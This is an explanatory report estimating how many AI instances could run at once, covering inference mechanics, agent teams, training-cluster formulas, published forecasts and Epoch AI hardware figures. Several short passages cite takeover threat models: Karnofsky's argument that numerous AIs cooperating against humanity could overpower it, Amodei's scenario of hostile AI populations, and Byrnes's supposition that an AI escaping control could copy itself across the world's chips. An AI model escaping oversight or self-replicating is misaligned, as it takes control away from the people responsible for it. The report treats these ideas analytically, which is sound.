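# How many AI instances could run at once, and what limits their coordination

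## What does it mean to run many instances of one AI model at once?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes what is likely to come next, adds one token (about three quarters of an English word) to the end, and repeats. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that store what it has learned. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion of them.

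Developers set a model's weights during training, when a large cluster of chips processes an enormous amount of text and gradually adjusts these numbers. Running the finished model is called inference. It doesn't change the weights, so a developer can load the same file onto as many chips as it owns and have the model work on many texts at once. Each running copy, working on its own text, is an instance.

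A developer can train an AI model once and then run many copies of it, which no employer can do with a person. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI computing, calls this "train-once-deploy-many". Developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, but running a copy takes only a few dozen. When training ends, the developer can use the training chips for other work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divides its computing power between research, training and inference (running trained models) for about a billion users, according to Epoch AI.

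### One set of weights, many streams of text

Holding one loaded copy of a model's weights takes roughly a few dozen GPUs, but that copy serves many instances at the same time. Dividing a company's GPU count by a few dozen therefore greatly underestimates how many instances it could run.

Inference has two stages. In the first, prefill, the chips process all the input tokens together. For each token, they compute and store numbers called keys and values, which are used to process later tokens. This store is the KV cache. In the second stage, decoding, the model produces its output one token at a time, computing each from everything before it. The text it can draw on at that moment is the instance's context, and the context window is the maximum length of that text. Because each token depends on the ones before it, adding chips does not let the model generate both halves of an answer at the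 same time. The main exception is a technique in which a small model guesses a few tokens ahead and the large one checks the guesses.

Decoding uses a chip poorly when only one instance is running, because moving the weights from memory to the arithmetic circuits for each new token takes longer than the arithmetic itself. Serving software can instead fetch the weights once and use them for many instances. The number of instances that one loaded copy of the model serves together is the batch size. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how serving software removes finished requests from the batch and adds new ones after every step, so that no request has to wait for the whole batch to finish.

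Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the memory reads for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips. At a reasonable batch size, each decoding step reads about 500 gigabytes of weights, however many instances share the step. An instance with about 8,500 tokens of context adds only about 0.28 gigabytes, for its own KV cache. Another instance therefore adds very little time to each step, until the batch grows so large that arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. After that, a larger batch only slows every instance's output.

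Many large models, including Kimi K2.6, are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the weights, called the active parameters. Kimi has about 32 billion active parameters out of a trillion. Processing a token requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, plus the computation needed to consult the context. The inactive weights still take up memory, since the next token may pass through them.

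The other feature is the size of the KV cache. Each instance needs its own cache, which grows with every token of context. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives figures for Llama 3 70B, a medium-sized model whose weights take up 140 gigabytes. With about 4,000 tokens of context, an instance needs 1.3 gigabytes of cache, so it would take more than a hundred such caches to equal the size of the weights. With 128,000 tokens, each cache takes up 42.9 gigabytes, and four of them use more memory than the weights.

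A "copy" of an AI model is therefore a stream of text with some memory attached, and it has no machine of its own. Philosophers also distinguish the copy from the machine when they ask which of these things, if any, could count as a mind. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) separates the model, the physical instance (a GPU running it) and the virtual instance (the model as it takes part in one conversation). One GPU can process several conversations in parallel, and successive inputs in one conversation can go to servers in New York, Texas and California. This report counts virtual instances, regardless of whether they could be minds.

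Instances in the same batch use the same weights but have no access to one another's work. Whatever an instance works out while it runs stays in its own context, and the weights do not change to record it. Several instances can start from an identical prompt, and Kwon and colleagues' software lets them share the cache for that part, but each needs its own cache from the first token on which they differ. If one instance solves a problem, the others can use its solution only when a person or program puts it into their contexts.

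### Agents, orchestrators and subagents

An instance that only answers questions stops when the answer is complete. An agent is an instance that can also use tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. It issues a command, the result goes into its context, and it decides what to do next. It may repeat this cycle hundreds of times. Some people already routinely run several agents at once. By June 2026, the heaviest 1 percent of daily users inside OpenAI regularly started more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, which requires agents working in parallel.

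Those agents may be working on entirely separate tasks. When several work on the same job, one agent is often in charge. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines this orchestrator as the agent that plans the task, creates subagents during the work, coordinates them and combines their results. The orchestrator gives each subagent a role, tools and a starting context. Teams often consist of copies of one model, but the orchestrator may also pick a different model for each subagent.

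Suppose someone asks why road deaths have fallen faster in some countries than in others, and names five countries. The orchestrator writes five short briefs and starts five subagents. Each one searches for statistics and reports on its country, reads perhaps 60,000 tokens of them, and sends back a page. The orchestrator compares the pages and writes the answer. Keeping the 300,000 tokens of source material out of the orchestrator's context is often as much a reason for the split as speed is. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026), a guide to the company's programming tool, recommends subagents for research that would otherwise load dozens of files into the main conversation. Anthropic describes the same exchange in the tool's current documentation, with the subagent working in its own context window and returning only a summary.

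Splitting the work among subagents saves time, but the speedup is smaller than the number of subagents. If planning takes one minute, each of the five countries takes ten and the final comparison takes two, a single agent needs 53 minutes. A team with five subagents needs 13, which is about four times as fast. Fifty subagents would not make the job forty times as fast, because the three minutes of planning and comparing would remain, and comparing fifty reports takes longer than comparing five.

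Gao and colleagues ran a similar test with ten models as the orchestrator. They measured how many subagents each model kept running on average, and how much time this saved compared with doing the same steps one after another. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. The time saved depended on whether the orchestrator had found parts of the task that could proceed without waiting for or repeating one another.

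Some work has few parts that separate instances can do independently. Anthropic's guide advises against using subagents when each step builds on all the previous ones, or when two subagents would edit the same file.

### Three different counts

Someone who asks how many AIs could run at once may mean any of three numbers, which can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

One measure of how many instances can run at once is the number of streams that a given set of chips can serve. It can reach the millions because instances doing unrelated work don't depend on each other and need only memory and a share of the chips' time. Epoch AI's estimate for the newest Nvidia chips in use at the end of 2025 implies about 14 million streams of 35 tokens a second, even with 128,000 tokens of input to each request. The number depends on the model, chips, context length, speed and software. Kwon and colleagues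 got two to four times as much text per second from the same hardware, at the same delay, mostly by wasting less of the memory set aside for KV caches.

Another is the number of human workers those streams equal, but one stream does not equal one worker. At 35 tokens a second, a stream produces about 26 words a second, day and night, which no person can do. But it may process far more text than a person would to get the same result, and it cannot do some jobs at all. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the number of workers for OpenAI by comparing the tokens OpenAI's models process in a day with the "effective tokens" a person gets through in a working day of reading, thinking and writing. The result holds only for tasks the models can already do, so it does not measure how much of the human workforce AI could replace.

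The number of agents that can usefully share one task has stayed at about ten thousand or fewer, because each added agent needs a piece of the work that is ready to start and a way to learn what the others have done. Moonshot reports up to 300 subagents on a task for Kimi K2.6, a figure that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) treats as evidence of the product's range and not as a reproducible result. By far the largest team settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. OpenAI puts its size at "on the order of 10,000 concurrent agents", though this is how many ran and not necessarily how many the problem needed. They worked for 88 hours, and the agents on the project sent each other almost 5 million messages, as reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's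 $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

The supply of streams probably did little to limit a second mathematical project. Early attempts to have agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem failed. According to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, the agents lost track of the state of the work and duplicated one another's efforts until they had a shared map of which statements depended on which. Anthropic reports that with that map, a team of agents finished in a little under two weeks and produced about six billion output tokens. On Epoch AI's figures, a single rack running Kimi K2.6 could write that many in about four hours if the requests were short and independent. Anthropic used a different model, and an agent's context is often long, so the project would have taken a rack longer than that, but a shortage of chips is unlikely to explain the two weeks.

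### Why the numbers matter

Much of the interest in running many instances comes from what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In this scenario, a company trains a model more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, then uses the same hardware to run millions of instances of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances can work on unrelated tasks or all work together as people would. Working on unrelated tasks requires little more than chips, but working together would require coordination on a much larger scale than the ten thousand agents that have shared a task so far.

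AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times the speed of human thought, using 6 percent of its computing power. The projection assumes large gains in efficiency. Even if the copies existed, their effect on the pace of AI research would depend on how much of that research they could do in parallel.

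In Epoch AI's simple economic model, output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is the computing power spent on running the AI, T is the computing power spent on training it, and c measures how well better training can substitute for more inference. Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Doubling the number of chips allows twice as many copies and a better AI, so if c is 1, output quadruples, before accounting for any fall in prices. This assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much work, which is reasonable when a million customers make separate requests but doubtful for one large project. Epoch AI lists this assumption among the model's unrealistic ones.

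Amodei worries about how much such a population could do before anyone had time to respond. He asks the reader to imagine advising a government when 50 million such geniuses appear, able to take ten actions for every one of ours. The AI systems might have hostile aims, criminals or a dictator might direct them, or they might put very many people out of work. These dangers do not all depend on the same count. Attempts to defraud a million different people require no cooperation between instances, so the risk there depends on the number of streams. Seizing control of a state would presumably take a great deal of cooperation.

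## How many copies could run on the compute that trained the model?

A developer that has just trained a leading model can still use the very large cluster of chips that trained it. That cluster could run hundreds of thousands of copies of the model at once, and perhaps many millions. Forecasters have relied on this argument since at least 2022 because it lets them estimate the number of copies for a model that nobody has built yet. They need to guess only how much text the model will learn from, how long its training will take and how fast each copy will write.

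### Deriving the number

The calculation compares the computation needed to write a token with the computation needed to train on one. Both are measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on a chip. A model with P active parameters uses about two operations per active parameter, or 2 × P FLOP, to write one token. In training, the model first predicts the token in a forward pass, which also takes about 2 × P FLOP. A backward pass then calculates how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, according to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. Training on a token therefore takes about 6 × P FLOP, three times as many as writing one with the finished model.

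Suppose training uses D tokens and takes S seconds. The cluster must then perform 6 × P × D ÷ S FLOP per second. A copy that writes r tokens a second needs 2 × P × r. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of copies:

copies = 3 × D ÷ (S × r)

The parameter count cancels out because a model ten times as large needs ten times the computing power both to train on the same text in the same time and to run each copy. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the same derivation in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*.

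His colleague Tom Davidson applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI had not published the details, so Davidson used outside estimates that training processed about 10 trillion tokens and took about 10 million seconds (115 days). If each copy writes 10 tokens a second, the number of copies is 3 × 10 trillion ÷ (10 million × 10) = 300,000.

One copy reading at 10 tokens a second would need nearly 12 million days to get through 10 trillion tokens. The training cluster did it in 115 days, as fast as 100,000 copies reading in parallel. Learning from a token takes three times as much compute as writing one, so the same cluster could run 300,000 copies writing at 10 tokens a second. Davidson offered a similar intuition on the 80,000 Hours podcast, saying that if developers train an AI on millions of days of experience, they can obviously run millions of copies. Without having done the calculation,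 he guessed that GPT-4's chips could run perhaps a million copies, and added that the true number might be lower.

In the formula, D ÷ S is the rate at which the cluster processes training text. A developer that trains on ten times the data in the same time needs a more powerful cluster, which can run ten times as many copies. If it keeps the old cluster and trains for ten times as long, it can run no more copies than before.

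Developers have built bigger clusters, partly because larger models need more text. A 2022 rule of thumb, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Davidson assumed for simplicity that each new generation of GPT would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data, and so take a hundred times the computation to train. Each copy would need ten times the computation to run, but the cluster would be a hundred times as powerful, so it could run ten times as many copies. He estimated 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6, though he was not describing the models that OpenAI later released under those names.

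### Forecasts from 2022 to 2024

Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, made an early and very large estimate in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes. He wrote that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He took his numbers from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the computation such an AI would need partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumed that training would take 10^30 FLOP, about 50,000 times as much as GPT-4 took, and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years.

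That is a total amount of work, so the number of copies running at once depends on how quickly the developer uses it up. The training cluster could run 300 million copies at once if training took a year, or about 900 million if the cluster was three times as powerful and training took four months. Karnofsky chose values that fit an early arrival of human-level AI, around 2036, and thought that Cotra's central estimates would give a still larger population. He argued that AIs no cleverer than people could overpower humanity by their numbers if they cooperated against it. On his figures, they would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population before they earned money to rent more chips.

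In his essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) expected many millions of AIs to run at once, perhaps as many as 100 million "human-equivalents". He assumed that the cost of producing a token from a leading model would stay about the same as models improved. GPT-4 cost less to use than GPT-3 had at release, which suggested to him that better methods were offsetting the cost of larger models.

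To illustrate his reasoning, suppose effective training compute grows by a factor of 10,000, with a factor of 100 from more chips and another 100 from better algorithms. By the Chinchilla rule, model size grows with the square root of training compute, so the model would need 100 times as much computation per token. If the better algorithms also cut the computation needed to run the model by a factor of 100, the computation per token stays the same. The cluster is 100 times as powerful, so it can run 100 times as many copies, whereas Davidson's assumptions would give only ten times as many.

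Amodei first forecast his millions of fast instances in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and expected clusters to be large enough to run them by about 2027. He estimated that they would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, based on the models of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds. Larger models run more slowly, but newer chips run them faster, and he thought the two effects had so far roughly cancelled out.

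Amodei doesn't show how he got "millions", but the formula makes it plausible. Writing a 500-word page in 20 seconds means producing about 33 tokens a second. A developer that trained a model on 100 trillion tokens in 100 days could run about a million copies at that speed. It could run ten times as many at a tenth of the speed, so multiplying the number of slow copies by the speed of fast ones would count the same chips twice.

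Amodei repeated the forecast almost word for word in January 2026, still giving 2027 as the date (Fortune, 2026). He does not derive the 50 million geniuses in his thought experiment from a number of chips.

### Why estimates for the same year differ so much

Late in 2024, participants in an AI safety course run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact collected the forecasts by Davidson, Aschenbrenner and Amodei and added their own. They estimated that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically anything a human professional can, would equal between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of human professionals. They calculated this by dividing the computing power of a future training cluster by the computing power needed to do one professional's work.

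For the size of the cluster they used projections from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. These put the largest feasible training run in 2030 at about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, nearly 10,000 times GPT-4's. The participants supposed that it would take 100 days. They then tried several assumptions about what the model would cost to run, with these results for 2030:

| Assumption about the cost of running the model | Human professionals equalled |
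|---|---|
| Training costs as many times more than one token as it did for GPT-3 | 7,800 to 90,000 |
| One AGI needs 10^15 FLOP per second, an estimate for the human brain | 22 million |
| The model is 100 times GPT-4's size and runs on all the chips one company might have | 20 million to 225 million |
| A token costs the same as for GPT-4 | 6.1 billion |

Each row gives a range because the assumptions about how many tokens a second match a working person differ by a factor of about 11. The rows differ from each other by far more, mostly because of how the participants divided the extra training computation between a larger model and more data.

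By the derivation above, a model's training compute divided by its compute per token is 6 × P × D ÷ (2 × P), or three times the number of training tokens. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its ratio was about 900 billion. Keeping this ratio fixed until 2030 assumes that developers will put all the extra compute into larger models and train them on as little text as GPT-3. That seems very unlikely, since Epoch AI expects between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens to be available by then. The participants call keeping the ratio fixed their least appealing method.

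At the opposite extreme, the developer would keep the model the size of GPT-4, so that the computation per token stayed fixed, and put all the extra computation into data. The model would need about 90 quadrillion tokens, more than four times the upper end of that range, so this method requires large efficiency gains of the kind Aschenbrenner expected. Splitting the increase evenly, as the Chinchilla rule implies, multiplies both the model's size and its data by about 95. The model would learn from around 950 trillion tokens, and its training cluster could run about 33 million copies at 10 tokens a second. That number of copies is close to those in the two middle rows of the table, which the participants reached in other ways.

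A population in the tens of thousands is still possible if each AGI must write far more to do the same work than a person would think or write. The participants account for this with a quantity they call "capabilities per token". At a value of 0.001, the AI needs 1,000 tokens to do what a person does with one, so the population should be a thousand times smaller. Their printed formula multiplies the compute needed to run each AGI by 0.001, which would make the population a thousand times larger. Their table correctly divides by 0.001, and the estimate based on the human brain drops from 22 million to about 21,000.

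Their account of Davidson's calculation also contains two errors. They give GPT-4's training compute as 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but their result of 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second follows only from Davidson's figure of 3 × 10^25. They also write training compute as 2 × parameters × tokens, when the factor should be 6. Neither error changes the 300,000 copies they report as his estimate.

The 6.1 billion estimate has a more serious problem, because it starts from a figure for ChatGPT's output that is probably too high. The participants assumed 26 million daily users, each getting 15 answers of 2,000 tokens, which makes 780 billion tokens a day. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given a figure of about 100 billion earlier in 2024. Usage was growing quickly, but it probably didn't grow eightfold in a few months. The participants also averaged their estimates across all years and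 got 2.8 billion, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest. Neither average describes the population in any particular year.

### Running a model is different from training it

The formula is accurate only if chips do as much useful arithmetic per second when they run a model as when they train it. They usually do less when running it, because they spend more time fetching data from memory. Benjamin Todd, whose work the BlueDot participants used, estimated that an Nvidia H100 chip could produce about 256 tokens a second with GPT-4, roughly 15 percent of its theoretical limit. If chips reach 40 or 50 percent of their theoretical limit during training, the number of copies falls to about a third, from Davidson's 300,000 to about 100,000.

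The loss is smaller for some models. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) uses the speed of actual chips instead of the formula. An H100 can produce about 2,000 tokens a second with Llama 3 70B, and Meta trained that model on about 24,000 GPUs. At 40 tokens a second per copy, the cluster could run 1.2 million copies. Llama 3 70B needs about 140 billion FLOP per token, so each chip would be doing 280 trillion a second, a little over a quarter of its maximum. Inefficient inference therefore seems to reduce the estimates by a factor of two or three, at least when contexts are short, which is small compared with the uncertainty about data and model size.

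Changes in how developers train models have probably raised the number of copies. The Chinchilla rule gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute, but a developer with many users also has to pay to run the model. Many developers therefore "overtrain" a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends. According to Epoch AI's summary of the evidence, a developer can do this until training takes about 16 times as much compute and running the model takes about a fifth as much, with no loss of quality. Finishing that training in the same time would require a cluster about 16 times as powerful, which could then run about 80 times as many copies.

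Developers now also do a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The formula doesn't account for this computation, because D counts only the text the model learned to predict. If reinforcement learning doubles both the computation and the training time, dividing D by the longer time gives half the right number of copies. It is safer to start from the total FLOP used in training, including reinforcement learning.

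Practice on long tasks can make training take far more compute than running a copy. Finnveden considers a model with 100 trillion parameters that learns only once from each hour-long task. If its developer trained it in three months, the cluster could afterwards process about a trillion tokens a second. But that cluster would need roughly 50,000 times the computing power of all the GPUs and similar chips he counted worldwide, so the example shows only that training on long tasks raises the number of copies that could run.

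Reinforcement learning has also produced models that reason at length before they answer, so running more copies does not necessarily get more work done. Davidson raised this possibility in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* (September 2023). In his example, the training chips could produce 40 million tokens a second, and the first AI able to do a researcher's job might need a thousand tokens to match one second of human thought. Even then, the chips could match 40,000 people thinking at once, while by his count only hundreds were working to advance the best models at the leading companies.

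The chips also have to be available. A developer that finishes one model usually wants to start on the next, and it may have rented the cluster and spent its budget. A reader raised the budget problem with Karnofsky, who replied that investors willing to pay for a speculative training run would surely pay as much again once the AI worked.

A developer should already have many chips for running models. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that uses 1 unit of computation for training and 100 for inference. If it used ten times as much for training, it could get the same quality with a tenth of the inference, reducing its total from 101 units to 20. By this reasoning, companies should use similar amounts for both. Such a company could run the full number of copies while training its next model, and about twice as many if it stopped training.

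### One cluster or the world's chips?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that the BlueDot participants were counting the wrong chips. He argued that in most situations people care about, AGI would soon run on much of the world's computing power. That would happen if someone leaked the weights, or if an AI escaped human control and copied itself. It would also happen through ordinary business, since a company whose AI can do any remote job can earn more from a rented chip than anyone else, so it could keep renting chips until none were left.

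The participants left out chips outside the developer's own cluster because companies would be competing for them, and because a government that built AGI would probably keep it on machines it controlled. They suggested multiplying the result by the number of separate AGI projects instead, and used a factor of four in their final figures.

Competition is a weak reason to expect AGI to stay on one cluster. Byrnes pointed out that if two companies with AGI bid against each other for a cloud provider's chips, the chips will run AGI whichever company wins. The bidding may reduce the number of copies one company can run, but not the world's total. He accepted that secrecy could keep AGI on one cluster, though he expected this to last only a few months. His objection seems right for forecasts that look further ahead than that. The training cluster still gives a reasonable estimate of how many copies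 a single developer could run in the first days, before it buys or rents more chips.

Byrnes himself suggested dividing all the world's computing power, including home computers, by 10^14 FLOP per second, his guess for what matches a human brain. In 2023 Finnveden estimated that the world's GPUs and similar chips could perform 4 × 10^21 FLOP per second, which by Byrnes's method is enough to run 40 million AGIs before counting home computers. Byrnes doubts that AGI will be a language model, and told the participants that they should probably ignore his number.

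Finnveden made a similar calculation for language models. He estimated that a quarter of those chips, running the largest model they could train in a year by the Chinchilla rule, could produce about 23 million tokens a second, enough for roughly 500,000 streams at 50 tokens a second. This is a minimum, because the same chips could run more copies of any smaller model. The model in his calculation would have about 11 trillion parameters, while Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion for each token, which helps explain why Epoch AI's figures for chips already in use come to about 14 million streams.

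## How many instances can existing chips serve?

The training-cluster formula leaves out memory, which often limits how many instances a chip can serve. In May 2026, Epoch AI published a more detailed estimate based on the speed of actual chips and the length of each instance's context. It covers Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, the main products of its Blackwell generation at the end of 2025. With short contexts, these chips could serve up to about 570 million instances at once. With the very long contexts that some agents build up, the number falls to about 14 million.

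### What limits a rack of chips

Epoch AI modeled a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6. At the low precision of the model's weights, the rack can do up to 720 quadrillion operations a second, and it can read 576 terabytes a second from memory. In the simplest case, each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output. The chips can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two limits the rack's speed.

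Arithmetic limits how fast the model reads its input, because the chips fetch the weights from memory only once. For 870 requests, the arithmetic takes about 870 milliseconds and moving the data takes less than 2 milliseconds.

When the model generates its output, reading from memory usually limits the speed. Fetching the weights once per token takes 868 milliseconds for all 1,000 tokens, however many requests share the batch. Each request adds about half a millisecond for arithmetic and another half a millisecond for reading its KV cache.

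While the memory is busy with one batch's output, the arithmetic circuits have time to spare, and serving software can use that time to read the next batch's input. If B is the number of requests in a batch, each batch then takes:

time in milliseconds = 1.5 × B or 869 + 0.5 × B, whichever is larger

The first expression is the time for arithmetic, and the second is the time for moving data. They are equal when B is about 870. A batch of 100 requests takes 919 milliseconds, and the rack generates about 109,000 tokens a second. A batch of 870 takes 1.3 seconds, and the rack generates about 667,000 tokens a second. A batch of 2,000 takes 3 seconds, so the total stays at 667,000 tokens a second and each instance gets about 330, compared with 770 in a batch of 870.

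The threshold of 870 is approximate. Epoch AI also gives 0.3 milliseconds instead of 0.5 for the arithmetic of writing, which would raise the threshold to about 1,090.

The threshold is much lower for longer contexts, at about 130 requests for 25,000 tokens of input. The model compares each token with the tokens before it, so the arithmetic for these comparisons grows with the square of the input length. The memory needed for the KV cache grows only in proportion to the length, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck with fewer requests.

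Kimi K2.6 also has an unusually small cache, because it stores compressed keys and values. This takes three or four times as much arithmetic when the model attends to its context, but far less memory. At 128,000 tokens, its cache takes up about 4.2 gigabytes, a tenth as much as Llama 3 70B's, although Kimi has 14 times as many parameters. A model with an ordinary cache would run out of memory much sooner.

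Speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead, can roughly triple writing speed at a given batch size. It doesn't speed up reading, so Epoch AI estimates that it raises a rack's total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

### From one rack to millions of chips

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 racks' worth of GB200 chips and 21,000 racks' worth of GB300 chips. These 3.4 million chips provided roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumes all of them run Kimi K2.6, with none set aside for training.

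Epoch AI compared the theory with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design. On average, the theory overestimated output by a factor of about five. Epoch AI corrected for this by assuming that chips achieve 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory speed, and lose 5 milliseconds on each step. This lowered its estimate for a GB200 rack from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

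This cut is much smaller than a factor of five because the theory was more accurate for high-output systems. But even the highest-output experiments used systems much smaller than a full rack, so the estimate still depends on extrapolation.

The table below gives Epoch AI's results for three input lengths, each with 1,000 tokens of output. Epoch AI doesn't convert these into numbers of instances, so the last two columns were calculated by dividing its totals by 35 tokens a second, which it considers the slowest speed users will accept.

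| Input per request | Output tokens a second, all chips | Most streams at 35 tokens a second | Streams per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 170 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 4 |

Epoch AI chose 8,000 tokens because it is slightly above the average request length on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Coding agents average about 25,000 tokens per request, and their sessions can reach several hundred thousand.

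The estimate of 14 million is probably too low for agents, because Epoch AI treats every request as new. An agent with 128,000 tokens of context has usually built it up over many steps, and if its KV cache is still in memory, the chips need to process only the newest tokens. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduces a test based on long coding sessions in which the system finds what it needs in the cache more than 95 percent of the time. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports OpenRouter totals of 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for people, and notes that agents are mostly rereading text they have already seen.

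If the caches were already in place, memory speed would be the main limit. At 35 tokens a second, a rack has 29 milliseconds for each token, in which it could read the weights and about 850 caches of 4.2 gigabytes at the measured efficiency. The 48,000 racks could then serve about 40 million streams with 128,000 tokens of context, nearly three times as many as in the table. Guessing ahead could increase the number further.

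There can also be more agents than streams, because the chips can serve one agent while another waits for a program to finish. If agents spend half their time waiting, the same chips can support twice as many. Keeping a waiting agent's cache on the chips takes up memory, but the racks have room for about 180 million caches of 4.2 gigabytes each beside the weights. The computers that run the agents' tools set a separate limit.

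On the other hand, Kimi K2.6 is less capable and cheaper to run than the best models. It scored 152 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for output from GPT-5.5, its leading model in April 2026, as Moonshot charged for Kimi's. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot sells close to cost. GPT-5.5 would then cost almost four times as much to run, and the chips could serve only about a quarter as many streams.

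### A test with real agents

Most hardware tests use artificial requests of a fixed length. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduces a test that replays recorded sessions in which coding agents fixed problems in public software. The sessions last up to 200 turns, and the input to each request ranges from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, averaging 27,000. The test doubles the number of agents until the system becomes too slow, then searches for the largest number the system can sustain.

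The threshold for "too slow" has three levels. The most lenient requires three quarters of requests to receive at least 20 tokens a second and 95 percent to receive their first token within 10 seconds. The stricter levels require 60 and 180 tokens a second, with shorter waits for the first token. The system may reuse KV caches and guess upcoming tokens, as commercial services do.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that each GB300 chip sustained 57.5 agents when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model. That is close to the table's 50 streams per chip for 25,000 tokens of input. The match is partly luck, since the model and speed requirements differ and the test allows cache reuse, but it suggests Epoch AI's estimate is at least the right order of magnitude.

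An H200, a chip from Nvidia's previous generation, sustained only 1.4 agents. A GB300 therefore served about 40 times as many, with about two and a half times the arithmetic speed. Part of the gap may come from software, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200. But older chips serve fewer agents than you would expect from their arithmetic speed, so the other 60 percent of the world's computing power would probably add much less than 60 percent to the number of agents.

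### More copies or faster copies

The operator of a set of chips can run fewer instances at a higher speed. AI 2027's forecast, from April 2025, gives an example with 1,000 specialised chips that it predicts a leading company will have in 2027. Each would do as much arithmetic as 100 H100s and have the memory speed of 200. The example model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes.

To run as many copies as possible, the company loads the model onto every chip and fills 11 terabytes of the remaining memory with KV caches. At the forecast batch size of 440 copies per chip, the 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies. To write one token for each of its copies, a chip has to read 16 terabytes of weights and caches. It can read 720 terabytes a second, so each copy writes 45 tokens a second.

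To run the copies as fast as possible, the company spreads each loaded model across ten chips and serves only ten copies from it. This makes 100 groups of chips and 1,000 copies in total. Each group has ten times the memory speed of a single chip and reads about 5.3 terabytes for every token, almost all of it weights. Each copy writes about 1,350 tokens a second.

The fast copies are 30 times as fast as the slow ones, but the chips can run only 1/440 as many, so together they produce about a fifteenth as much text. Using fast copies may still make sense when a task has many steps that must be done in order. For unrelated tasks, the slow copies get far more done.

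The batch size of 440 requires the model's KV cache to be about ten times smaller than an uncompressed one, which the forecast does not state. With the model dimensions it gives and 20,000 tokens of context, an uncompressed cache would take up about 250 gigabytes, so only 44 would fit on a chip. A tenfold reduction is plausible given how much Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache.

The forecast predicts that a company will choose something between the two extremes, and will have 4,000 of these chips for running AI researchers in early 2027 and 10,000 by the end of the year. It gives two results for the end of 2027. Its summary has a million copies running at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. Its detailed table has 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second, or about 320 words. The summary implies two and a half times as much text as the table. The table's figures are better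 to use because they are consistent with the forecast's numbers for chips and model size.

### What one company could run

Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates for five large American developers give computing power in H100-equivalents. This unit, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), rates a chip by how many 8-bit operations it can do per second relative to an Nvidia H100. A Google TPUv7 chip, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

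| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

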